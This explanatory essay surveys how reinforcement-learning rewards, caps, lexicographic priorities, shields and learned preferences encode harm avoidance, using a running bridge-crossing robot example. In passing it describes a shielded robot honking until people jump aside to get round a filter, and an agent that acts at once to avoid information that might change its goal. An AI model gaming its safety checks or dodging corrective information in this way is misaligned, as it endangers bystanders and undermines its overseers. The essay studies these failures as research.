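Whether a reward can express an aim depends on how strictly "express" is defined. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, there is always one that works. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs it by assigning +1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. But to write this reward, a designer must already know the right action in every state.

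Training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the right order.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that for some lists of policies a designer might consider acceptable, no reward that depends only on the present step makes every policy on the list better than every policy off it.

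Their counterexample has the same structure as this case. A robot crosses two bridges in turn, and the city wants it to keep left on both or right on both, so that people know where to stand. Keeping left earns a reward of a on the first bridge and c on the second, while keeping right earns b on the first and d on the second. The acceptable policies score a + c and b + d, and the policies that switch sides score a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the other two. The problem disappears if the state on the second bridge records which side the robot used on the first. Using several rewards also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any list of deterministic policies can be captured by some set of rewards.

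Abel and colleagues also generated random lists of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the lists had no reward that could express them. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

Abel and colleagues tried the algorithm on a standard test in which an agent walks across a grid to a goal, slips sideways 35% of the time and has to avoid a fire. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. On squares beside the fire, the agent chose a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, didn't quite produce either policy, but the reward from the algorithm did. Finding that reward depended on knowing the environment. They also prove that even if a list of acceptable policies can be expressed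 by a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both.

Skalse and Abate start with several separate rewards, such as one for each person's well-being, and ask which ways of combining them a single reward can reproduce. They prove that a single reward can reproduce only weighted sums. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes lexicographic ordering and constraints. It also excludes maximin, which ranks policies by their score on whichever reward comes out lowest.

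The result extends a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members choose between gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A designer who merges separate rewards for several people into one number has therefore adopted a weighted form of utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest total well-being.

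Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to where you started". Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and reward the agent accordingly. But no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task depends on the environment only trivially. Penalties for side effects, such as relative reachability, are also modal. Richens and colleagues similarly proved that no reward based only on outcomes avoids needless harm in every environment.

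### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose the robot has a third option at the bridge, creeping past the person at walking pace. This earns 7 points and has a 2% chance of causing a fall. The table gives each policy's score for three harm weights.

| Policy | Task reward | Chance of a fall | Score if w = 40 | Score if w = 80 | Score if w = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 10 | 5% | 8 | 6 | 4 |
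| Creep past | 7 | 2% | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Wait | 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Creeping past is a compromise, since it is safer than crossing at once and faster than waiting. But a designer cannot make the robot choose it by adjusting the weight. Creeping past beats waiting only if w is below 50, and it beats crossing at once only if w is above 100.

On a graph of task reward against safety, the Pareto front is the curve of policies where any gain in one means a loss in the other. A weighted sum selects the points that a straight line touches first as it moves in from outside the curve. Creeping past lies in a dent in the curve, behind the line joining the other two policies. The moving line always touches one of those two first, so no choice of weights selects creeping past.

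If random policies are acceptable, the dent doesn't matter much. A robot that crosses at once on a random 40% of occasions and waits on the rest earns 7.6 points on average, more than it would earn by creeping past, with the same 2% chance of a fall. However, the people on the bridge may object, because anyone there when the robot crosses faces the full 5% risk. The designer also can't single out this mixture by choosing a weight. At w = 80 it scores 6, but so do always crossing, always waiting and every other mixture of the two.

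In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study goals that depend in this way on how often the agent ends up in each situation. They show that no fixed reward can express such goals in general. They turn the problem into a game in which one player keeps changing the reward while the other learns to maximise it.

### The dispute over scalar reward

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued more broadly that maximising a reward in a rich environment could give rise to every ability we associate with intelligence. One of their examples is an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, drive vehicles and persuade people to help.

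Their best argument for using a single, or scalar, reward is its generality. They say one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and cautious or risk-seeking aims. A method that could maximise reward in general would also solve special problems, such as balancing several objectives, whereas a method designed for one special problem usually doesn't carry over to others.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse this argument. They argue that a method that handles several rewards is more general, because a single reward is the special case in which the number of rewards is one. They also find the pebble example worrying because it closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in AI safety, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to do so. Some readers objected that Silver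 and colleagues had never said that the reward must be a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* replies that Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar in the body of their paper.

Vamplew and colleagues' most persuasive argument is that storing harm separately lets people change its weight without retraining the agent. Suppose the robot has trained with a harm weight of 40 and has stored one combined value for each action, 8 for crossing and 6 for waiting. If the city raises the weight to 120, the robot has to learn the values again, and it may knock people into the river while doing so. A robot that had stored task reward and harm separately could immediately calculate the new values, 4 for crossing and 6 for waiting. Engineers could also see from the separate figures how much risk the robot had accepted and for what gain, whereas combined values would show them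 only that crossing scored highest.

In longer tasks, the separate values depend on how the agent will act later, so recalculating their weighted sum is not enough when the weight changes. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose that the agent learn a set of policies for different trade-offs, and that people choose one, review the results and adjust the choice. This takes more computation, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues that in practice problems are usually easiest to specify with several objectives.

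Their argument from biology is weaker. They say that the brain can't be maximising a single reward because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. But an ordinary reward function can depend on the state, and the state can include hunger and thirst. They also accept that evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals with many separate drives, so an agent trained on one reward might develop something similar. They reply that designing the separate objectives directly is more practical.

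An agent with separate rewards still has to choose one action, and Ecoffet and Lehman observe that multi-objective RL finds the efficient trade-offs without deciding which one to use. The two sides also address partly different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what could produce intelligence, and a single reward might well be enough for that. For a robot that can injure people, being able to check and change the trade-off matters more, which favours keeping separate rewards for harms.

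### What an expected total leaves out

An expected total doesn't depend on who is harmed. If a fleet of robots is expected to cause ten falls a year, the total is the same whether 1,000 people each face a 1% risk or the same ten people, who live beside the route, each fall once a year. The total is also the same whether ten people each spend one day in hospital or one person spends ten days there.

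A designer who cares about how harm is spread across people can square each person's harm before adding. Ten people with one day of harm each then count as 10, and one person with ten days counts as 100. The resulting utility is concave, meaning that each further day of harm to a person lowers it by more than the previous one.

Squaring each person's days in hospital is hard to build into a reward, because the penalty for a day depends on how many days that person has already had. The first day adds 1 point and the tenth adds 100 − 81 = 19. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank every possible history in the same order, the total under one is the total under the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So no reward on the same states can turn the total into a nonlinear function of itself, such as its square. They note an exception for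 environments where the agent never returns to an earlier state, but the designer would need to know such an environment in detail. Adding each person's running total to the state also works, but it makes the set of states much larger.

Maximin gives the worst-off person complete priority. It would let a hundred people each break a leg to spare that person a bruise, as long as the hundred were still better off than that person afterwards. Skalse and Abate suggest training agents on a smoothed version of maximin, so that standard gradient methods can improve the policy.

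An expected total also fails to distinguish rare catastrophes from frequent smaller harms. Suppose one delivery route kills one person every year, and another, which takes dangerous chemicals past a stadium, has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Both routes have an expected toll of one death a year. An agent that learns from simulated experience may even learn to treat the stadium route as harmless, because there is about a 90% chance that the disaster never happens in 100 simulated years.

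Risk-sensitive methods change what the agent maximises. One option is to penalise the variance of the total, but this can have perverse results. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, chance decides whether 0 or 1 injuries occur in the morning, and the robot then chooses whether 0 or 1 occur in the afternoon. If the variance penalty is large enough, the robot causes an injury after a harmless morning and none after a morning with an injury, because the daily total is then always one and its variance is zero.

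Another option is to minimise conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages harm over only the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Over the worst 1% of years, the average is 1 death on the ordinary route and 100 on the stadium route, so the agent avoids the stadium. The estimate still depends on having seen or modelled the disaster.

Squaring the yearly death toll also steers the robot away from the stadium, and unlike a variance penalty, it never rewards an extra death. But it can increase the average number of deaths. The stadium route has an expected penalty of 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, while a route that kills 31 people every year has a penalty of 31² = 961. The robot would therefore choose the route with 31 certain deaths a year over the one that averages one.

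## Keeping harms separate with limits, priorities and filters

A designer who doesn't want the robot to accept falls to save time can keep harm out of the reward. Three common ways to do this are capping the expected harm, ranking the avoidance of harm above the task, and blocking harmful actions before the robot takes them.

### A cap on expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary model, with a cap on each. A cost function works like a reward function, except that it counts something to avoid. In the definition that Rosen and colleagues use, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

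maximise J(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

where J is the expected total reward, Cᵢ is the expected total of cost i, and dᵢ is its cap.

Suppose harm at the bridge is the number of people the robot knocks into the water, and expected harm is capped at 0.02 per delivery. Crossing at once has an expected harm of 0.05, which is over the cap. If the robot crosses at once with probability p and otherwise waits, its expected harm is 0.05p and its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. Reward rises with p, so the best p is the largest one the cap allows, 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. This gives an average of 7.6 points and is the mixture that no harm weight could make the only optimal policy.

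Engineers often find such policies by Lagrangian training, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It turns the cap back into a penalty, with a multiplier λ (lambda) that changes during training. The agent maximises

reward − λ × (harm − 0.02)

and after each round λ rises if the harm was above the cap and falls if it was below, though never under zero. Suppose λ changes by 100 times the difference. A round of crossing then raises it by 100 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 3, and a round of waiting lowers it by 2. Starting from λ = 0, the robot crosses for 27 rounds, until λ reaches 81. Crossing is now worth 10 − 0.05 × 81 = 5.95 before the constant, against 6 for waiting, so the robot waits, λ drops to 79, and it crosses again. From then on λ hovers around 80. It can stay there only if the robot crosses in two rounds out of five, which is the 40% that the cap allows. An engineer who stops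 training at any one round gets a robot that always crosses or always waits, so the engineer has to combine policies from many rounds or train one that chooses at random.

The multiplier is a harm weight, so the designer has not avoided putting a weight on harm. But the designer now chooses how much harm to accept, and training finds the weight needed to stay within that limit. With a fixed weight of 100, the robot began crossing when the company raised the penalty for waiting from 4 points to 6. With a cap, the multiplier rises to (10 − 4)/0.05 = 120 and the expected harm stays at 0.02.

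The robot isn't penalized for harm below the cap. With a cap of 0.05, it crosses at once every time, ignoring a risk-free detour that would lower its score by only a hundredth of a point. A cap on the total also doesn't protect any particular person. Suppose the robot makes half its deliveries over a north bridge, where waiting loses 4 points, and half over a south bridge, where waiting loses 8. The risks are the same on both bridges, so the robot uses its whole allowance in the south, where crossing at once saves more points. It crosses at once on 80% of its trips over the south bridge and on none over the north bridge, so only people on the south bridge face a risk, which is 4% per delivery. A separate cap for each bridge would prevent this, but the designer would have to anticipate the problem.

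### Caps that no policy can meet

With a cap of zero on expected harm, the robot never crosses while someone is on the bridge, however long the wait. This works only if waiting is completely safe. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a cyclist will run into the waiting robot, and the designer counts that harm too, every policy has some expected harm and none meets the cap.

Two caps can also conflict. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, models the bridge with one cost function for pushing a person into the water and another for letting someone drown. If the robot has to risk pushing someone in to reach a drowning person, setting both caps to zero can forbid every action. A designer who thinks direct harm matters more can keep the cap on pushing at zero and raise the cap on drowning.

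Caps above zero can conflict in the same way. Suppose the person in the river will drown unless the robot crosses at once, and the cap on falls from the bridge is 0.02. The robot can then cross at most 40% of the time, so the person drowns at least 60% of the time, and no policy can also meet a cap on drowning below 0.6. Lagrangian training doesn't flag this conflict. The multipliers keep rising, and the robot's behaviour comes to depend on how fast each one rises, which is a technical setting rather than a moral judgment.

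### Strict priority

A lexicographic ordering gives an answer even when two aims conflict. In the definition in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the designer lists rewards R₁, R₂ and so on in order of importance. If V₁ is the expected discounted total of R₁, V₂ that of R₂, and so on, then

- Π₁ is the set of policies with the highest V₁,
- Π₂ is the set of policies in Π₁ with the highest V₂,

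and the agent continues down the list. The paper gives Asimov's laws as an example of aims with this structure. It also presents two families of learning algorithms, one that learns action values and one that adjusts the policy directly, and proves that they converge.

If the robot ranks avoiding pushes above rescue, and rescue above delivery, it waits and the swimmer drowns. If it ranks rescue first, it crosses. People may dislike either ranking, but each one determines what the robot does.

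A robot that gives avoiding falls strict priority over saving time will accept any delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) calls this lexicographic order "too rigid" because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. In deep RL, the lower aims may have no effect at all, because they count only when options tie on the higher aim, and a network's estimates of risk almost never tie exactly. If the network estimates the risk of one route at 0.00012 and another at 0.00013, the robot takes the first, even if the difference is noise and the first route takes an hour longer.

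### A weight that guarantees the order

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, showed how to get lexicographic behaviour from an ordinary reward. Their method builds an ethical environment, a decision process whose reward makes ethical behaviour the agent's best choice. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the designer in the group's multi-agent work first specifies separate rewards for the agent's own objective and for ethics, then combines them into a single reward, a step known as ethical embedding.

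For one moral value, the combined reward is

R₀ + w × (Rₙ + Rₑ)

where R₀ is the reward for the task, Rₙ penalises breaking a norm, and Rₑ rewards praiseworthy actions. The weight w is just large enough that every policy that maximises the total also maximises the ethical part. After that, as Dargasz notes, any standard RL algorithm can train the agent.

The group tested this version on a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to work. The agent can throw the rubbish aside, possibly hitting another agent, or take the time to carry it to a bin. Depending on the weight, the best policy was to ignore ethics, to avoid hitting anyone but do no more than that, or to use the bin. Using the bin scored 0.59 on the task and 0.24 on ethics, and the next most ethical policy scored 1.43 and 0.12. The weight therefore had to exceed

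(1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7

With a weight just above the minimum, an agent trained by Q-learning settled on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The guarantee assumes that some policy breaks no norm and is also the most praiseworthy one available, which excludes real dilemmas such as the bridge with someone drowning beyond it.

The 2023 method ranks several values in a strict order. The agent's own objective, called "achievement", is one of them and may never come first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the ordering with four actions in a single state. The table lists the values from most to least important and gives each action's weighted total, using weights of 4, 3 and 1.

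| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 47 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 33 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

The weighted totals rank the actions in the same order as the strict ranking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any lexicographic ordering if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the policy doesn't change over time. Their proof works by finding the policy that gains most on the lower aim for each unit it loses on the higher one, then setting the weight above that rate. At the bridge, that rate is 4/0.05 = 80 points per fall.

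This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward can't reproduce a lexicographic ordering except in trivial cases. Their proof requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, while Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues only need it to rank the best policy first. Suppose one robot wastes a whole day without risking a fall, and another waits properly but crosses at once on one trip in a hundred. The first robot ranks higher under a strict ordering, but the second scores higher with a weight of 81. If training stops before it finds the best policy, the weighted reward may therefore favour a policy that the strict ordering ranks lower.

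The weight also has to suit the environment. On a wider bridge, where crossing at once has only a 0.1% chance of causing a fall, the weight has to exceed 4,000. If the options vary continuously, there may be no weight large enough. Suppose the robot can choose any speed v from 0 to 1, saving 4v points at a risk of 0.05v². With a weight of w, the total is 4v − 0.05wv², which is highest at v = 40/w if w is at least 40. A weight of 4,000 slows the robot to a hundredth of full speed. A strict ordering would stop it completely, but no finite weight can.

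Finding the weights takes a lot of computation. The method handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of values. A million states is also very few for deep RL, where a state may be a camera image. *Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025), a report on work in progress, proposes using lexicographic deep RL to avoid the heavy computation of earlier methods. The proposal is for two objectives, with safety always ranked above the task.

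The group's main practical example is a simulated self-driving car with the values of safety, achievement and comfort. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, report that the car learned to follow the ranking of these values it was given and behaved differently under different rankings. Knoks and Slavkovik object to counting achievement as a moral value, since doing a task well is closer to self-interest. They argue that a designer who ranks achievement above another value has trained the agent to put its own task ahead of a moral consideration. They also object that the ranking stays the same in every context.

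### Thresholds

A designer can make a strict ordering less rigid by adding a threshold. The robot then reduces risk only until it is low enough, and chooses among the remaining options by how long they take. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* contrasts this approach, which secures a set amount of alignment before maximising performance, with one that keeps trading the two off against each other. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest setting a minimum level for each virtue, so that designers select only policies that meet them all.

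A robot with a threshold of 0.02 expected falls acts the same as one with a cap of 0.02, as long as some policy meets that limit. When no policy does, the capped problem has no solution, but the robot with a threshold can still choose the policy with the least harm.

A threshold can treat nearly equal risks very differently. If the threshold is a 1% risk of a fall per crossing, a risk of 0.99% counts as no worse than zero, while a risk of 1.01% is unacceptable however much time the crossing saves. A small sensor error can therefore reverse the decision. Small risks also add up. Ten crossings at 0.99% each have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one fall, although each crossing is below the threshold. A threshold for the whole day would limit the total risk, but the robot's state would have to record how much risk it had already taken.

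Another version accepts any option whose risk is close enough to that of the safest one. Suppose the robot has three routes: a footbridge with no risk that takes 10 minutes, a towpath with a 0.8% risk that takes 6, and a road with a 1.6% risk that takes 2. If it accepts anything within one percentage point of the safest route, it rejects the road and takes the towpath. If the footbridge then closes, the towpath becomes the safest route and the road comes within one point of it. The robot then takes the road, which doubles the risk it imposes on people, even though it wasn't using the footbridge.

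Rosen and colleagues build a kind of threshold into the score they use to test agents. They rank norms in what they call a morality chain and rate an agent from 0 to 1 on each. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of each higher norm is

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in rating that they want to count. With β = 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and adding a third norm above them gives it a weight of 20,200. A difference of 0.01 on a higher norm then outweighs any possible difference on all the norms below it. Smaller differences have no such guarantee.

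In one of their dilemmas, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it, killing three, or pushes a bystander in front of it, killing one. If a norm against personally harming someone ranks above a norm of minimising deaths, diverting the trolley scores 0.997, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. This is the intended order, but diverting the trolley to save two lives raises the score by only 0.002. An agent's average score could easily fail to show whether it tries to save them.

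### Blocking an action

A filter, which engineers often call a shield, removes some of the agent's choices without changing its values. Dargasz describes a pre-shield, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and a post-shield, which replaces the agent's chosen action with a safe default if that action is unsafe. In a variation on the post-shield, the agent supplies a ranked list of actions and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

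Suppose the robot's stored values are 10 for crossing and 6 for waiting. When someone is on the bridge, the shield blocks crossing, so the robot waits. It would wait even if crossing were worth 10,000, because the shield's decision does not depend on the values.

Emery Neufeld and colleagues developed a post-shield called a normative supervisor. As Dargasz describes it, the supervisor contains a set of moral rules in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which rules can have exceptions. For example, the rule "stay off an occupied bridge" might not apply if the person on the bridge waves the robot across. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements, works out the agent's obligations in each situation and checks whether an action complies with them.

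A filter has to look further ahead than the next action. If the robot needs three metres to stop and someone steps onto the bridge two metres in front of it, blocking "drive on" is too late. The filter should have limited the robot's speed earlier, which requires a model of how the robot moves and what people may do. The filter also needs a rule for uncertain harm. If it blocks every action with any chance of a fall, the robot may never move, but allowing a small chance raises the same difficulty as any other threshold.

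An agent trained with a filter in place learns to get as much reward as it can from the actions the filter allows. If the filter only blocks contact with people, the robot may learn to sound its horn until the person jumps aside. Its designers would have to notice this and add another rule.

When every action breaks a norm, a pre-shield leaves the agent no permitted actions, and a post-shield's default action breaks a norm too. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does then. The robot could stop, but at the bridge that means waiting while someone drowns. Allowing whichever action breaks the fewest rules treats all rules as equally important, so scratching a railing counts as much as pushing a person into the river.

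Ranking the rules avoids this, but adds a priority ordering to the filter. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies this approach to self-driving cars, with a planner that searches for decisions that satisfy as many of the important rules as possible. Dargasz's agent learns priorities among moral reasons from feedback.

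### Duties to help

Filters suit prohibitions because a single action can break one, whereas failing to help someone usually takes more than one action. A robot that moves one metre away from a drowning person hasn't yet failed to rescue them, since it can still turn back.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Once a run of the system has violated a safety property, no later event can undo the violation. A system can still satisfy a liveness property after any finite sequence of events.

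Dargasz applies the distinction to people who have fallen into the river and can't climb out, but aren't in danger of drowning. The robot ought to pull them out eventually. However long it delays, it could still do so later, so a filter never detects a violation. The robot can therefore keep delivering parcels indefinitely without taking a forbidden action.

A filter can enforce the duty if it has a deadline. If the person can stay afloat for 20 steps and the robot needs 12 to reach them, the filter can allow 8 steps of other work and then block everything except the rescue. But the filter then has to plan the rescue itself, because an agent trained only to deliver parcels hasn't learned how to pull someone out of the water. Dargasz thinks the duty is more accurately described as requiring the robot to switch tasks, and uses RL to train the robot for the rescue.

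### Comparison with duty-based ethics

Duty-based, or deontological, ethics holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Limits, priorities and filters all seem like ways to build this idea into a machine, since each restricts what the robot may do for the sake of its task. But the rule against trading harm for task success means something different in each design.

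Under a cap, no amount of reward justifies expected harm above the limit, but the robot may freely trade harm for reward below it. The limit works more like a pollution quota than a duty, because a duty not to push people off bridges doesn't permit even a low rate of pushing. A defender of caps can reply that a duty not to impose unreasonable risks needs a limit somewhere.

Under a lexicographic ordering, no gain on a lower aim can make up for any loss on a higher one, but harms at the same level still add up. Suppose the robot's brakes are failing on a slope, and it can stop by knocking one person into the river now or roll on and knock in two people later. If its highest aim is to minimise the number of people it knocks in, it will knock in the one. Many duty-based theories forbid breaking a duty once even to avoid breaking it twice later, because they treat a duty as a limit on what someone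 may do, not as a count of violations to minimise.

A filter that checks only the next action comes closer to this view. It blocks the first push without counting the later ones, but the robot then rolls on and hits two people. Some philosophers would accept that result. Others think a duty gives way when enough is at stake, and they then have to say how much is enough. Most duty-based theories also include duties to help, which a filter handles badly. In the bridge dilemma, Dargasz thinks morality may well require risking pushing someone to save the drowning person, which few engineers would call safe behaviour.

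## Learning moral standards from people and acting when they conflict

Caps, rankings and filters require someone to write down what counts as harm and how much is acceptable. Few people could say how many minutes of delay they would have to avoid to justify a 1% risk of knocking someone over, though they make such choices whenever they cycle along a towpath. Engineers can try to learn the standard from how people behave, from which of two results they prefer, or from moral judgments generated by a language model trained on their writing.

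### Learning from demonstrations

Ordinary RL starts with a reward and finds a policy. Inverse RL starts with examples of good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. Engineers often assume that this reward is a weighted sum

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ (phi) is a feature they have chosen, such as minutes saved or people knocked into the water, and the weights are unknown. The program totals each feature over the demonstrations. It then guesses some weights, trains a policy on them and totals the same features for that policy. If the policy knocks in more people than the demonstrators did, the program adjusts the weights and tries again.

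Many different harm weights can explain the same behaviour. Suppose people at the bridge wait when crossing has a 5% chance of causing a fall, but cross when the chance is 0.5%. If waiting loses 4 points, waiting at 5% fits any weight above 80, and crossing at 0.5% fits any weight below 800. Robots with weights of 100 and 500 would both match the demonstrations, but at a 2% risk the first would cross and the second would wait.

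Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, tested inverse RL on the video game Pac-Man. The player eats dots in a maze and loses if a ghost catches him. Eating a special capsule lets him briefly eat the ghosts for extra points. The researchers used sparing the ghosts as a stand-in for a moral rule, which the program had to learn from 100 demonstrations. They generated these demonstrations with another agent instead of human players. They trained that agent with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then had it make a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error.

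The table compares the game's own rewards with the weights the program learned, first from ordinary play and then from play that spared the ghosts.

| Event | Game's reward | Learned from ordinary play | Learned from ghost-sparing play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Winning | 500 | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 0.282 | −0.971 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.949 | −0.234 |

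The program learned that eating ghosts was bad, but not how bad. Its weights make eating a ghost four times as bad as losing, whereas the reward used to train the demonstrator made it at most twice as bad. The weights from ordinary play are also distorted, since they value eating a ghost twice as much as winning. Noothigattu and colleagues consider those weights almost equivalent to the real ones because they lead to much the same play, but the play may differ more in another maze. The program could learn the rule only because the researchers had included "ghosts eaten" among the four features.

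They then trained two policies, one on the game's rewards and one on the learned weights. The first averaged 1,676 points. The second averaged 1,269, close to the maximum of 1,370 without eating ghosts, and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. A third program, the orchestrator, chose which policy controlled Pac-Man at each step. It learned to use the first policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, the second while any ghost could be eaten, and then the first again. They kept the two policies separate so that an observer can always see which one is in control.

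The orchestrator's own reward combined the two, with a share λ for the learned weights and 1 − λ for the game. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was 0.22 or above. The program learned what to avoid from the demonstrations, but the researchers still had to choose λ, which set how much avoiding it counted.

Sparing ghosts is also an easy rule to write down. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) produced the same behaviour from a set of written norms about benevolence. Demonstrations are more useful for standards that people follow but can't state.

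### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrators need to be able to do the task. Someone who couldn't steer a delivery robot can still watch two crossings and say which was better, and RL from human feedback uses judgments of this kind. In its usual form, a network learns to give each piece of behaviour a score, r, that predicts the raters' choices. A common assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is

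1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 73% of raters prefer waiting to crossing, waiting scores about 1 point higher, and if 90% do, it scores about 2.2 points higher. Engineers then train the agent with the learned score as its reward.

This formula turns agreement among raters into strength of preference. If every rater thinks waiting is slightly better, the predicted difference grows without limit. Suppose someone is drowning beyond the bridge. Half the raters think the robot must cross to save them, and the other half think it must never risk pushing anyone in. Crossing and waiting then get the same score, although every rater thinks the choice is important. If the engineers add this score to the delivery reward, the robot's choice will depend only on how late the parcel is.

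Knoks and Slavkovik cite a suggestion that human feedback is becoming the dominant way to give RL agents moral behaviour. They point out that this behaviour can't be reproduced in new environments, and that the agent can't justify a decision except by reporting that it maximised the reward.

### Cake or death

An agent that learns its moral standard from people will be unsure of it for some time, and may have to act before it learns more. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, treat the right standard as a hidden part of the agent's environment. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the whole state and assigns probabilities to what it can't see. Demonstrations, feedback and spoken instructions are evidence about the standard.

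Their first example is a deliberately absurd problem called Cake or Death. The agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing to do is to bake people a cake or to kill them. If baking is right, baking earns 1. If killing is right, killing earns 3. The wrong act earns 0. The agent can also ask which is right, at no cost, and then act on the answer. With equal odds, the expected rewards are

- ask first: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2
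- kill without asking: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- bake without asking: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

so the agent asks. No separate rule makes it cautious. It asks because the answer will help it choose better. If asking delays the act by one step, the agent needs a discount factor above 0.75 to prefer asking, since 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

The formulation also avoids a problem that Abel and colleagues describe, following Stuart Armstrong. An earlier post, *Cake, or death!*, considers an agent that weights each possible standard by its probability of being correct. If the agent judges its future choices by its current mixture of standards, it values a killing at 1.5 and a cake at 0.5. It expects that asking which standard is correct would lead it to bake half the time and kill half the time, for an average of only 1. It would therefore kill at once and avoid any information that might change its choice. In the version by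 Abel and colleagues, the agent pursues the same hidden standard throughout, so it can't make its goal easier by avoiding information.

If the agent cannot ask, however, it kills, because the numbers are larger under the standard that favours killing. It would kill whenever it put the chance that killing was right above one in four. Knoks and Slavkovik, who assess these systems using metanormative theory, also object that the example makes killing people the morally right act in one of its states.

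### Moral uncertainty

Someone can know every fact about the bridge and still not know whether it is right to risk pushing one person in to save another. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. A person in this position gives each moral theory a credence, a probability that it is correct.

The simplest way to act on credences is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. As Ecoffet and Lehman set it out, each theory i has a function Wᵢ that says how choiceworthy an action and its result are, and the agent's reward is

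R = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + …

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. Any RL method can then train the agent. As with harm weights, though, the result depends on the units, and the theories may have no common scale.

Their main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for X people and the agent can divert it towards one person. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. A deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. If the agent gives the two theories equal credence, it diverts the trolley when X is above 2. The deontological theory would rank the options the same way if diverting scored −10, but the agent would then divert only when X is above 11. The deontological scores don't count people as the utilitarian ones do, so there is no basis for choosing between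 −1 and −10.

### Voting between theories

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for rules in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units. They compare these rules with voting systems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no deterministic voting system can have all three of these properties:

- Non-dictatorship: the result doesn't always follow one voter chosen in advance.
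- Pareto efficiency: if every voter prefers A to B, the system doesn't choose B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the system chooses A over B, adding another option doesn't make it choose B.

In Nash voting, a separate RL agent represents each moral theory. The agents receive equal voting budgets, and at each step they spend some of their budgets on votes for or against the available actions. The program multiplies each agent's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The agents train against one another, each learning to get the best result by its own theory.

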